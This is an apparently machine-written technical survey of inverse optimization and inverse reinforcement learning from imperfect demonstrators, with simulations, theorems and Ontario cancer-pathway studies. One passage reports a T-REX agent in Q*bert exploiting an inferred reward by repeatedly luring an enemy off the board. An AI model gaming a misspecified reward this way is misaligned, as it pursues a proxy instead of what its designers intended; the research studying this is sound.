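Suppose P's toll takes the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, and a logit traveller has w = 0.5 and β = 1. Even with unlimited trips, minimizing the suboptimality loss gives w = 0.6. Every weight between 0.33 and 0.6, including the true one, minimizes the decision distance. More closely spaced tolls would narrow this interval.

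Consistency requires more computation. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the decision distance is NP-hard by showing that any method for it would also solve a hard approximation problem for three-dimensional tables of numbers. Without noise, the inverse problem is easy. Their direct algorithm tries every point on a grid of parameter values, and they recommend it for at most four or five parameters. With ten values for each parameter, five parameters need 100,000 trials and twenty need 10²⁰. For larger problems, they propose a semiparametric method that first smooths the records by averaging decisions made in similar circumstances, then minimises a suboptimality loss.

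The consistency proof is harder to apply to routes than the two-route example suggests, because it requires errors that average out to zero around the optimal decision. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that errors cannot do this if the optimal decision is unique and every recorded decision is feasible, as a completed trip must be. The trips on P and Q average to 80% of P and 20% of Q, however many trips the analyst records.

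On a larger network, the decision distance can select the wrong route. Suppose that 37% of travellers on the five-arc network take S-A-E, 37% take S-B-E and 26% take S-A-B-E. S-A-B-E shares an arc with each of the other two routes, but those two share none. The average squared distance is 2.22 if S-A-B-E is best and 2.26 if either of the others is, so the method returns costs that favour the least popular route.

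### Tests of the Fenchel-Young loss

In one simulation, Li and colleagues had a decision-maker divide up to 3 units among ten options. Each option's cost is the sum of a known number, which changes from case to case, and an unknown parameter, whose true value is always 0.5. They added standard normal noise to each decision's ten entries and averaged the results over 100 runs. The parameter error is the sum of the ten absolute errors, so an estimate of all zeros or all ones would have an error of 5. The decision error is the squared distance between the best decisions under the inferred and true parameters.

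| Loss | Parameter error, 50 decisions | Parameter error, 1,000 decisions | Decision error, 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young | 1.30 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Semiparametric | 2.46 | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Suboptimality | 3.81 | 4.56 | 1.60 |
| Optimality residual | 4.25 | 4.96 | 8.40 |

With more data, the suboptimality loss gave parameter estimates further from the true values, but the error of its decisions fell from 3.90 to 1.60. This is probably because an equal error in all ten parameters leaves the order of the options unchanged. The semiparametric method's estimates also failed to improve, although Aswani and colleagues prove the method consistent. Li and colleagues note that smoothing works poorly when many circumstances vary at once.

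In another simulation, the Fenchel-Young loss did less well when the noise was in the objective instead of the decision. The decision-maker sets each of ten entries to −1 or 1, choosing −1 if the parameter, again 0.5, plus a known number between −1 and 1 is positive. With noisy decisions, the parameter error fell from 1.26 to 0.26 as the data grew from 50 to 1,000 cases. With noise added to the parameters before each choice, the error was 1.83 at 50 cases and 1.69 at 1,000. None of the other four methods had a smaller error at 1,000 cases.

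A short calculation gives the point where it stalls. A decision-maker without noise would pick −1 in 75% of cases, and the noise lowers this to about 67%. The fit matches average decisions, and a parameter of 0.33 without noise would also give 67%. As with P and Q, the method therefore fits the noise as a weaker preference, and the estimate settles near 0.33 instead of 0.5. Ten errors of 0.17 add up to 1.7.

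Li and colleagues also ran a shortest-path test on 45 districts of central Los Angeles, joined by 93 arcs. They used travel times recorded by Uber in 2018 and 2019. Every trip runs from Aliso Village in the east to MacArthur Park in the west. The method sees the weather, the time of day and the quickest route, and it has to predict the quickest route under new conditions. With two years of data, of which 40% served as the test set, the predicted routes took this much longer than the quickest ones:

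| Method | Extra travel time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young | 0.84% | 11 seconds |
| Maximum optimality margin | 3.26% | 1,218 seconds |
| Optimality residual | 12.40% | 281 seconds |
| Semiparametric | 29.28% | 839 seconds |
| Suboptimality | 30.41% | 256 seconds |

The maximum optimality margin method favors costs that make the observed route optimal by a clear margin. The suboptimality loss has its usual weakness, which is that zero costs fit every route perfectly. When its solver failed, Li and colleagues set all costs to zero, which amounts to picking an arbitrary route.

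A computer, not a driver, worked out these routes from the recorded times, so the demonstrations contain no mistakes. The scores also measure routes rather than arc costs, and trips between a single pair of end points leave the arc costs largely undetermined. The test supports the Fenchel-Young loss as a fast way to forecast good routes, but it provides little evidence about whether the loss can recover a driver's preferences.

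### Measuring the uncertainty

All these methods return a single set of costs. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) instead compute a probability distribution over possible costs and use it to find a region that should contain the true costs with 95% probability. They built one algorithm for each of two noise models.

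If the noise is in the decision, the algorithm proposes costs, solves the forward problem for every case, and keeps or rejects the proposal depending on how probable the recorded decisions are under those costs. If the noise is in the objective, the decision-maker solves each case exactly but with slightly different costs, so the algorithm infers costs for each decision separately and estimates the centre of their distribution. The second model suits routes better because every observed decision is feasible. For example, if a traveller's daily weight on time followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the traveller took P on 80% of days, the centre of the distribution would be 0.58.

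However, any weight above 0.5 explains a trip on P. The algorithm must pick one, and its answer depends partly on that choice until trips under other conditions narrow the range. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi prove that the distribution concentrates on the true costs if, among other conditions, every wrong set of costs would lead to a different decision in some share of cases.

The algorithms were tested on linear problems with 20 unknown costs, with each test repeated 100 times. The regions contained the true costs in 93% to 99% of runs. At the lower of two noise levels in the decisions, the typical angle between a sampled cost vector and the average one fell from 43 degrees with 50 cases to 3 degrees with 1,000, and the largest run took nearly 23 hours. At the lower noise level in the objective, the angle fell from 40 to 8 degrees, and the largest run took 11 minutes.

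The regions are wide at 50 cases because solutions to a linear problem lie at corners, where many costs lead to the same decision. For problems with a curved boundary, the regions were smaller from the start. Shortest-path problems are linear, so an analyst with 50 trips should expect a lot of uncertainty even if the noise model is right. Each algorithm received only data from its own noise model, so the 95% figure does not apply when the analyst has picked the wrong noise model.

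### Pooling repeated decisions

Ahmadi and colleagues proved that repeated observations of one decision cannot narrow down its costs. Their pooled method therefore fits a single decision to all the records and reports every cost vector that makes that decision optimal. In their simulations, they took the optimal decision in a random linear problem and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable, which could range over 20 units.

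In problems with ten variables, the median total error of the estimated decision fell from 1.5 with 10 records to 0.06 with 10,000. A further step moves the estimate to a nearby corner of the feasible region if the data allow it. This step recovered the exact decision in 75% of problems with 10 records and in all of them with 1,000 or more.

Ahmadi and colleagues compared the cost vector that their solver returned with the true one by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The median cosine was between 0.07 and 0.23 and did not rise with more records. When they used the returned costs to choose a new decision, the median error with ten variables was between 66 and 81, because these costs make a whole face of the feasible region optimal and the solver may pick any corner of it. A simpler method that minimised the duality gap, a form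 of the suboptimality loss, estimated the decision less accurately but found costs with median cosines between 0.28 and 0.74.

This success with decisions again depends on the errors averaging to zero. Given the trips on P and Q, the pooled method would treat the 80/20 mixture as the traveller's true decision and return w = 0.5, the only weight that makes a mixture optimal.

### Compromise weights and how to avoid them

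Suppose a traveller who cares mostly about time takes P on 99 trips out of 100. On the other trip she gets lost on a detour that takes 4 units of time and has tolls of 4. The trips on P alone would fit any weight w from 0.5 upwards. The detour costs 4 at every weight, so its gap from the best route is smallest where the best route's cost is highest, at w = 0.5. One lost trip in a hundred therefore moves the suboptimality estimate to 0.5. This is what Kitaoka calls a compromise weight, which makes a mistake look less bad by misrepresenting what the traveller wants.

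Kitaoka's outperformance loss compares the best decision overall with the best one that is at least as good as the demonstrator's in every respect. It is zero when some optimal decision meets that condition. P and Q are both quicker and cheaper than the detour, so the lost trip adds nothing to the loss at any weight, and every weight from 0.5 upwards fits. The method does not help with the original 80/20 trips, because neither P nor Q is better in both time and toll. The outperformance loss then equals the suboptimality loss and gives a weight of 0.5.

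Kitaoka compared the two losses on five problems, using three optimisation algorithms for each, and the outperformance loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The problems, none of them a shortest-path problem, were packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs on a machine, choosing films, and choosing research papers from two collections.

In the knapsack problem, each entry of the optimal decision had a 20% chance of falling by one, so errors could only make the demonstrator's decision worse. With the most successful of the three algorithms, the new loss found weights that matched or beat every observed decision in 98% of runs with 20 weights and 76% with 100, compared with 16% and 0% for the suboptimality loss. The single defeat was also on this problem, with an algorithm that probably had too little time to converge.

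Kitaoka scored each set of weights by how far its decisions fell short of the demonstrator's in each component, using the same decisions the weights were fitted to. This score is close to what the new loss minimises, and it does not measure the distance to the true weights. These wins therefore do not mean that the method recovers the demonstrator's objective better.

For some problems, the outperformance loss provides no information about the demonstrator. Kitaoka proves that for a certain class of feasible sets, equal weights always have zero loss. For example, if a decision divides ten hours between projects, equal weights make every division optimal, whether the demonstrator cares about one project or all of them. Such weights may be useful for building a planner that does at least as well as a flawed human, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what the human was trying to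 do.

### Errors missing from the simulations

The simulations use only independent random errors, usually drawn from the same distribution for every decision. They include no shared false beliefs and no mix of skilled and unskilled demonstrators, and the decision-maker always knows every option. Adding noise directly to a decision produces records that no traveller could generate, such as 0.7 of a trip along one arc.

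Unlike random error, ignorance can mislead the analyst even when trips vary, as with the traveller who did not know about AB. Suppose that all travellers have w = 0.65 and take the best route they know, but one in five doesn't know about P. P is the better route at tolls of 3 and 4, so 80% take it at both. Because the share doesn't change, a logit model fitted to both tolls would give w = 1, which means that travellers don't care about tolls. At a toll of 5, the model would still predict 80% on P, but everyone would take Q.

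## Simulated tests of reward inference from demonstrators of uneven skill

In the examples so far, nothing in the data marked the mistaken or uninformed trips as worse than the others. An analyst often has a little more information, such as which attempts failed, how the attempts rank, who made each one, or how large each demonstrator's error can be. IRL researchers have tested all four kinds of information in simulations, where they control both the true reward and the demonstrators' skill. Most of these tests measure how well an agent trained on the inferred reward performs, which is easier than checking the reward itself.

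### Failed and ranked demonstrations

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, used failed attempts as examples of what to avoid. Maximum-entropy IRL finds a reward whose policy has the same average features as the demonstrations, where a feature is a measurable property such as the number of collisions. They instead label each attempt a success or a failure and look for a policy whose features match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures, and the optimisation problem remains convex. On simulated and real-robot data, their method converged faster and generalised better than standard maximum-entropy IRL, especially when there were few successes.

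A ranking carries more information than two labels. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give each state a reward. If R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of two attempts, T-REX assumes that a judge prefers attempt j with probability

exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))),

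and it fits the network to make the given preferences as probable as possible. This is the logit model again, but it now describes the judge's choices, so the demonstrators can all be poor as long as the judge is good. A ranking also removes the perfect fit of the zero reward, which predicts every comparison no better than a coin toss.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a partly trained agent and ranked them by their true scores. A new agent trained on the reward inferred from these rankings beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. On a simulated hopping robot, the method tolerated errors in about 15% of the ranked pairs. Crowd workers ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs of Atari recordings correctly, and a new agent trained using their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

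An agent can score highly even when the method infers the reward poorly. In the game Q\*bert, the new agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best recording, although the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Hero, it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best recording.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes D-REX, which needs no judge to rank attempts. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random more and more often, and ranks the noisier attempts as worse. T-REX then infers a reward from this ranking. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. A theorem in the paper suggests why rankings help. Each comparison excludes a half-space of reward weights, and if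 these half-spaces were random, seven of them would exclude 99% of the possible weights.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance, and the traveller who doesn't know about AB violates this assumption. With the arc costs used for her earlier (SA 1, SB 6, AB 1, AE 5, BE 1), each of her trips costs 6, while choosing at random at each junction would cost 5.75 on average. The random trips include the lowest-cost route, S-A-B-E, and D-REX would rank them all below hers.

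Comparisons can also be made between moments within one attempt. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, marked the points where people operating a robot arm began to correct a mistake, and trained a model to value these points less than the moments before and after. Giving less weight to the faulty stretches raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 41% to 80%.

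### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Without labels or rankings, the analyst may still know who made each demonstration. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i two parameters of her own:

- a deviation εᵢ, which is the difference between the reward she acts on and the true reward r;
- a precision βᵢ, which is the β of the Boltzmann model.

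Demonstrator i's choices follow that model, with r + εᵢ as the reward. Someone with a misprinted map has a large deviation εᵢ, and someone careless has a low precision. The method estimates r and all the demonstrators' parameters together by maximum likelihood.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that standard IRL, which treats everyone as one expert, can do no better than the average demonstrator if each provides the same number of trajectories. Their own method can do better, but they also prove that the true reward is only one of many that maximise the likelihood. A demonstrator's behaviour may reveal the reward she acts on, but not how to divide it between the true reward r and her deviation εᵢ. The model could set r to zero and attribute the whole reward to the deviations.

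To prevent this, the version for complex tasks penalises large deviations by their squares. For fixed values of the rewards that the demonstrators act on, the penalty is smallest when r is their average. For example, if three travellers act as though AB cost 1, 1 and 4, the shared estimate is 2. If all three have the misprinted map, which gives 3 instead of 1, the shared estimate is 3 and every deviation is zero. The method can therefore correct individual misjudgements but not one that all the demonstrators share.

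The main simulation avoids this problem. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the deviations from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the errors tend to cancel across demonstrators. They tested 121 combinations of accuracy and precision on a small grid, with five demonstrators and 40 trajectories from each. Policies trained on the inferred rewards did 30.3% better on average than policies from standard IRL, and the gain was greatest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate. They examined the inferred rewards themselves only on this grid, and they offer no guarantee that these rewards are closer to the truth than the ones standard IRL infers.

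A newer method estimates expertise from differences between people. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, in her own proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict who made each choice and uses the predictions to separate the two behaviours, but it can't identify which one is optimal. Suppose one traveller takes AB on 90% of her trips and another on 30%. The first is the expert if AB is the right choice, but the second is if AE is right. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert about at least one choice.

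With that help, their agents did about as well as agents trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when each demonstrator acted optimally just 5% to 15% of the time. However, the method learns how to act well and does not infer what the demonstrators wanted.

### Imperfect experts beside an optimal one

A mistake is more informative if the analyst knows how much reward it lost. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study the case where an analyst observes one optimal expert and several imperfect ones, and knows an upper bound on how much reward each imperfect expert loses.

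Suppose the optimal expert takes S-A-B-E, so S-B-E must cost at least as much. A second expert takes S-B-E, and the analyst knows that her route costs at most 2 more than the best one. S-B-E must then cost between 0 and 2 more than S-A-B-E, while the optimal expert's route alone would set no upper limit on the difference. A method that treated both experts as optimal would have forced the two routes to cost the same.

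An imperfect expert helps most when she behaves quite differently from the optimal expert but does nearly as well. She adds nothing if she takes the same route, or if her bound is so loose that every possible reward satisfies it.

Imperfect experts provide extra information, but Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set with them never takes less data than with the optimal expert alone, and can take much more if the imperfect experts choose some of their actions only rarely. Their results are purely theoretical and still require an optimal expert whom the analyst can identify.

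### A declared bound for every demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow every demonstrator to be imperfect. The analyst declares a bound εₖ on the optimality gap of each demonstrator k.

On a road network, let xₖ be the flows of demonstrator k, averaged over her trips. A list of arc costs c is feasible if some set of node prices p satisfies

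- p(i) − p(j) ≤ the cost of the arc, for every arc from i to j;
- c′xₖ − p(S) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k.

These are the duality conditions for the inverse shortest path problem with a tolerance added, and setting εₖ to zero restores complementary slackness. The same prices apply to every traveller because the highest possible p(S) is the cost of the cheapest route, which doesn't depend on who is travelling. Stage one of the colon cancer method uses the same constraints but treats the gaps as unknowns and minimises them, whereas Kim and colleagues fix limits on the gaps in advance and keep all the costs that satisfy them.

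For general IRL problems, state values replace the node prices and occupancies replace the flows. A policy's occupancy is the share of discounted time it spends on each action in each state. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the bounds a fixed unit.

Each demonstrator adds one linear constraint, and the joint feasible set is the intersection of everyone's sets, so a new demonstrator can't enlarge it. She shrinks it exactly when some reward still in the set would give her a gap above her bound. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If she spends a share α of her time on actions that nobody took before, and the others took n different actions in total, then a bound below α/n guarantees that she shrinks the set. With α = 30% and n = 100, this condition requires a bound below 0.003.

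### Ann, Ben and the baseline

An example shows what these constraints leave open. A trip has two legs, and on each leg a shortcut saves 3 compared with the main road. Ann knows only the first shortcut and Ben knows only the second. Each loses exactly 3 compared with the best route, and the analyst declares a bound of 3 for both.

The true costs satisfy both constraints. So do costs under which each shortcut is 3 *more* expensive than the main road, because Ann then loses 3 on the first leg and Ben loses 3 on the second. Costs that make all the routes tie also satisfy both constraints.

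Kim and colleagues choose among the feasible rewards with a baseline policy, which the analyst believes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over this baseline. The result for Ann and Ben depends entirely on who serves as the baseline:

| Baseline traveller | Inferred saving on each shortcut |
|---|---|
| Always takes the main roads | 3 |
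| Chooses at random on each leg | Undetermined |
| Always takes the shortcuts | −3 |

Only the first baseline is actually worse than Ann and Ben, and using it gives the right answer. The random traveller does exactly as well as they do on average, whatever the costs are, so comparing them with it cannot help identify the costs. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy when no natural baseline is available, but here that would not settle the answer.

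The baseline is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It distinguishes the savings from their negatives, which the demonstrations and the bounds cannot do.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity as the largest optimality gap that the truly optimal policy could have under any reward in the feasible set. If this gap is zero, the policy is optimal under every feasible reward.

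Their first theorem uses how close the demonstrators are to the optimal policy. For any weighted mix of demonstrators, the worst-case gap is at most the sum of the differences between how often the mix and the optimal policy take each action, plus the mix's average bound. The mix with the smallest total gives the strongest guarantee. The theorem is useful when at least one demonstrator is nearly optimal and has a tight bound. It guarantees nothing for Ann and Ben, who are each wrong on half of the trip.

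The second theorem does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. For every reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than some amount δ, it requires a demonstrator who can rule that reward out. Her gap must already be within δ of her bound under some correct reward, and switching from that reward to the wrong one must raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises hers. Her gap under the wrong reward then exceeds her bound, which excludes that reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every such reward, the worst-case gap is at most δ.

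This condition is much more demanding than sufficient coverage, which is how Kim and colleagues describe it. It implies that under every seriously wrong reward, the optimal policy earns more than at least one demonstrator. The reversed shortcuts violate this, since Ann and Ben would then both do better than the traveller who takes both shortcuts. A reward given only for an action that the optimal policy never takes also violates it, because the optimal policy would earn nothing. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a gap smaller than the largest share of time any policy could spend on such an action.

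### Ten novices against one expert

Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard estimators can stay wrong in cases where the first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small error.

The case against maximum entropy can be told with travellers at A. Suppose that AB is better than AE, and that the two rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. An expert takes AB 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01. Ten novices always take AE, and their bound of 1 excludes nothing. The analyst sets the expert's β at 5 and the novices' at 0.5. Starting from a tie, each choice pulls the estimate in proportion to β:

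- the expert pulls towards AB with a force of 5 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 4.9;
- the novices pull towards AE with a force of 10 × 0.5 = 5.

The estimate therefore favours AE, and more novices would make the estimate worse. The novices have no influence in the feasible-set method. If AE were better by more than about 0.01, the expert's gap would exceed her bound.

In this proof, the analyst fixes each β in advance from the declared bound. Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate β from the data and also allow each demonstrator a deviation, so the proof doesn't cover their method.

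The argument against ranking uses an example with three roads and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best road. Two mediocre demonstrators take the best road on, say, 5% of their trips and the second road on the rest. The fourth demonstrator always takes the third road. The analyst knows only that each of the other demonstrators is better than the fourth. Two of these three comparisons mainly support the second road and one supports the best road, so T-REX's formula gives all the reward to the second road.

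This failure depends on an incomplete ranking. If the analyst adds that the best demonstrator is also better than the two mediocre ones, the same formula gives all the reward to the best road. But sometimes no complete strict ranking exists, as with Ann and Ben, who are equally good and differ only in what they know.

### Twenty portals

For their main simulation, Kim and colleagues built a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries an agent from its entrance to an exit elsewhere. A demonstrator who doesn't know a portal moves as if it weren't there. The researchers compared two kinds of group. In one, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. In the other, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knows them all. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories, and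 the results are averages over 20 random maps.

The error is the optimality gap of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward.

| Group | Method | Error, 1 demonstrator | Error, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Rising skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Rising skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

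The first group is the harder test because nobody in it comes close to optimal behaviour. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators act as if it didn't exist, and maximum entropy treats what most demonstrators do as evidence of what is best. With the same data, the feasible-set method removed almost nine tenths of its initial error.

The error measure is lenient, however. A constant reward would have zero error, since every policy is optimal under it. The baseline keeps the method from returning a constant reward, but a low error doesn't show how well the inferred reward separates good policies from bad ones. Kim and colleagues also don't report how much true reward an agent would earn if trained on the inferred one.

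The simulation doesn't test individual bounds either, because every demonstrator had the same bound of 0.1. The maximum-entropy method also used the same β of 1 for every demonstrator. In the second group, neither method had any information that the later demonstrators knew more. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, which they say did worse than both, and included no method that estimates expertise.

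They attribute the success with one-portal demonstrators to their second theorem, but its condition fails on this grid. A policy could walk to an ordinary square near the middle and keep trying to enter a portal there forever. From a random starting square, it would spend about 60% of its discounted time on an action that the optimal policy never takes. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error below about 0.6, which is more than any error in the table. The theory doesn't yet explain the experimental fall from 0.389 to 0.043.

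### Arithmetic with five tools

Kim and colleagues also tried the method with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. Each task is an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. The five demonstrators are scripts that can each use only one tool. When a step needs another tool, the script writes "unknown" in place of the tool's name.

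The researchers trained the model to score answers and tested whether it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over groups of one to five demonstrators, it did so in 70.2% of cases with the feasible-set method and 32.3% with maximum entropy. A reward that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right 50% of the time. The feasible-set method's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

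Much of this advantage could come from the baseline. The baseline answer has "unknown" in place of every tool name, so it contains the same mistake that the demonstrators make. With all five demonstrators, one gives the right tool at each step and the other four give "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves +1/5 for the right tool and −1/5 for "unknown", before the bounds have any effect. Maximum entropy had no comparable information about which outputs were mistakes, so the comparison can't show how much the bounds contributed.

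Here the language model stores the inferred reward. The demonstrators are scripts, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone could recover a language model's objective from its behaviour.

### Where the bounds come from

The recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds are true. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. With the main-road traveller as the baseline, the inferred saving on each of Ann and Ben's shortcuts equals the declared bound. An analyst who declares 1 for both infers savings of 1, and one who declares 5 infers savings of 5. An analyst who declares 0, believing that both are optimal, concludes that the shortcuts save nothing.

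The analyst would get no warning of the mistake. The feasible set is never empty, because costs that make all routes tie satisfy any set of bounds, even false ones. Kim and colleagues describe an additional constraint that excludes these ties, which she can use if she knows that one demonstrator is better than another by at least some positive amount. Contradictory claims could then leave no feasible reward, which would show that at least one of them is wrong.

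When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This works if the validation data include an independent measure of success. Checking how well the method predicts more of the same demonstrations would be a poor substitute, as Shah and colleagues showed with their mazes.

An outside measure of skill could also supply the bounds. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and beginners. The team could use lap times to work out how far each driver falls short, but only by assuming that they are all trying to drive as fast as possible, which is much of what the analyst wanted to infer.

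## Evidence from cancer patients' records

Unlike simulations, hospital records contain no true costs to compare with the inferred ones, so two large studies from the Canadian province of Ontario used patients' survival to test the inferred costs. Both applied the two-stage method, which fits reference routes first and outcome-labelled routes second. The researchers inferred arc costs from one group of patients, gave a later group concordance scores and found that patients with high scores lived longer. This may be partly because sicker patients take different routes through a hospital. In one of the studies, other costs that fitted the recommendations equally well gave the opposite result.

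### From 108 reference routes to two

Chan, Eberg and colleagues studied stage III colon cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes or organs. Their reference routes come from a flowchart of recommendations published by Cancer Care Ontario, the provincial government's adviser on cancer care. The recommended care is an endoscopy, scans of the abdomen and chest, surgery to remove the tumour, a consultation with an oncologist and at least six cycles of chemotherapy. Several steps allow alternatives, such as an X-ray or a CT scan of the chest, so the flowchart contains 108 routes.

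The researchers built a network of 13 activities. Nine are scans, procedures, extra consultations and visits to the emergency department. The other four are the ways a route can end: completed chemotherapy, partial chemotherapy, a consultation without chemotherapy, or surgery alone. Each activity has a start node and an end node. The arc between them has the cost of the activity itself, and each arc between activities has the cost of doing one straight after the other.

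To keep the network small, the researchers merged scans that serve the same purpose and assumed that each required consultation accompanied its procedure. This reduced the 108 routes to two, one with CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and the other with an MRI or ultrasound scan of the abdomen. Readers therefore cannot tell from the costs whether a chest X-ray is better or worse than a chest CT.

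Two routes provide little information about the rest of the network, so clinical experts supplied twelve rankings. Eight compare single activities and four compare stretches of a route. Three of those four rank the endings from best to worst, with completed chemotherapy first and surgery alone last. The cost of the last arc after completed chemotherapy is fixed at −1. Because the costs form a circulation and only one arc leads out of this ending, the chemotherapy arc must also have a cost of −1. Completing chemotherapy therefore lowers a route's cost by 2 before any patient data are used.

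The data cover 763 patients diagnosed in 2010, of whom 257 died within four years. Each patient's route runs from 30 days before diagnosis to one year after it, or to the last cycle for those who completed chemotherapy sooner.

### Survival among later patients

The test cohort included 4,826 people diagnosed between 2012 and 2016, of whom 1,464 died during follow-up. The researchers excluded anyone with incomplete data and anyone who died within a year of diagnosis, because patients who died that early had no chance to finish treatment. That left 4,242 patients and 880 deaths. Both totals fell by 584, so everyone excluded had died, and the analysis omits two fifths of the deaths.

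The researchers describe no such exclusion for the 2010 patients, whose routes helped set the costs. A patient who died two months after surgery could not have completed chemotherapy, yet her unfinished route would have counted as evidence about which steps are associated with death.

The results are hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which people still alive die at a given moment, and a hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.80 means the first group dies at 80% of the second's rate. The ratios multiply, so if each step of 0.1 in a score has a ratio of 0.80, three steps have a ratio of 0.80³, or about 0.51.

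Each 0.1 increase in the concordance score was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.84), after adjustment for age, sex, rural residence, earlier outpatient visits, other illnesses, screening history, the cancer's substage and grade, emergency surgery and length of hospital stay. Without these adjustments, the ratio was 0.70. The adjustments therefore removed more than a third of the association on the logarithmic scale that such models use.

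Chan, Eberg and colleagues found the same pattern with the plain optimality gap. Patients in the third with the largest gaps died at 2.16 times the rate of those in the third with the smallest.

### Swapping the survivors and the deceased

In the study's most informative test, the researchers swapped the labels of the survivors and the deceased in stage two and repeated the survival analysis. The new costs fitted the two reference routes exactly as well as the old ones.

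| Comparison | Hazard ratio, correct labels | Hazard ratio, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Each 0.1 rise in score, unadjusted | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 1.35 (1.26 to 1.44) |
| Each 0.1 rise in score, adjusted | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.84) | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.24) |
| Middle third against lowest third, adjusted | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.72) | 1.03 (0.86 to 1.24) |
| Highest third against lowest third, adjusted | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.47) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.59) |

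These two sets of costs give opposite results, and many other sets lie between them. With one arc fixed at −1, the costs that best fit the reference routes form a convex set, so any weighted average of the two solutions fits equally well. Moving gradually from the first solution to the second should take the adjusted hazard ratio from 0.80 to 1.15, passing through 1, where concordance has no relation to survival. The swap changed only the labels, so all these costs are also consistent with the twelve expert rankings.

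Chan, Eberg and colleagues call the swap an extreme case, and it does not show what a typical choice among the permitted costs would do. They present it as a reason for using patient data, which is fair if the aim is a score that predicts survival. But it also means that the direction of the association came from the outcome labels and not from the panel's recommendations. If later patients with high scores live longer, that confirms that the pattern of 2010 still holds, but not that the costs express the panel's priorities. Researchers could test that by leaving some of the twelve rankings out of the fit and checking whether the inferred costs reproduce them, but Chan, Eberg and colleagues report no such test.

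### Counting edits instead

Edit distance is a useful comparison because it uses no outcomes and counts every change to a route equally. Chan, Eberg and colleagues tried three versions on the test cohort: one that allows only insertions and deletions, one that also allows substitutions, and one that adds swaps of neighbouring activities. All three predicted survival. Their adjusted intervals for a rise of 0.1 were 0.80 to 0.87, 0.82 to 0.89 and 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the inferred costs.

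The researchers found the differences statistically significant, but a step of 0.1 may not mean the same thing on different scores. If one score varies less between patients, each step on it covers a larger difference in care. Their tests on smaller samples avoid this problem because significance does not depend on a score's units. In random samples of 300 patients, two of the three edit distances were typically no longer significant at the 5% level, while the inferred costs still were. The researchers describe the advantages as modest.

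A separate study from the same agency, with several of the same authors, suggests that the gains from inferring costs may be smaller still. In *Development of population‐level colon cancer pathway concordance measures and association with survival*, Ieraci, Eberg and colleagues (2022) scored 5,228 stage III patients by insertions and deletions alone. A rise of ten percentage points in the score was associated with an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.78 (0.74 to 0.81). The two studies adjust for different variables, so their results are not directly comparable, but an analyst who only wants to predict survival may gain little by inferring costs.

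### Nested networks for breast cancer

Chan, Forster and colleagues could not use a single flat network for breast cancer, partly because there were too many recommended routes. In the largest group of patients, five optional tests give 2⁵ = 32 recommended routes through diagnosis alone.

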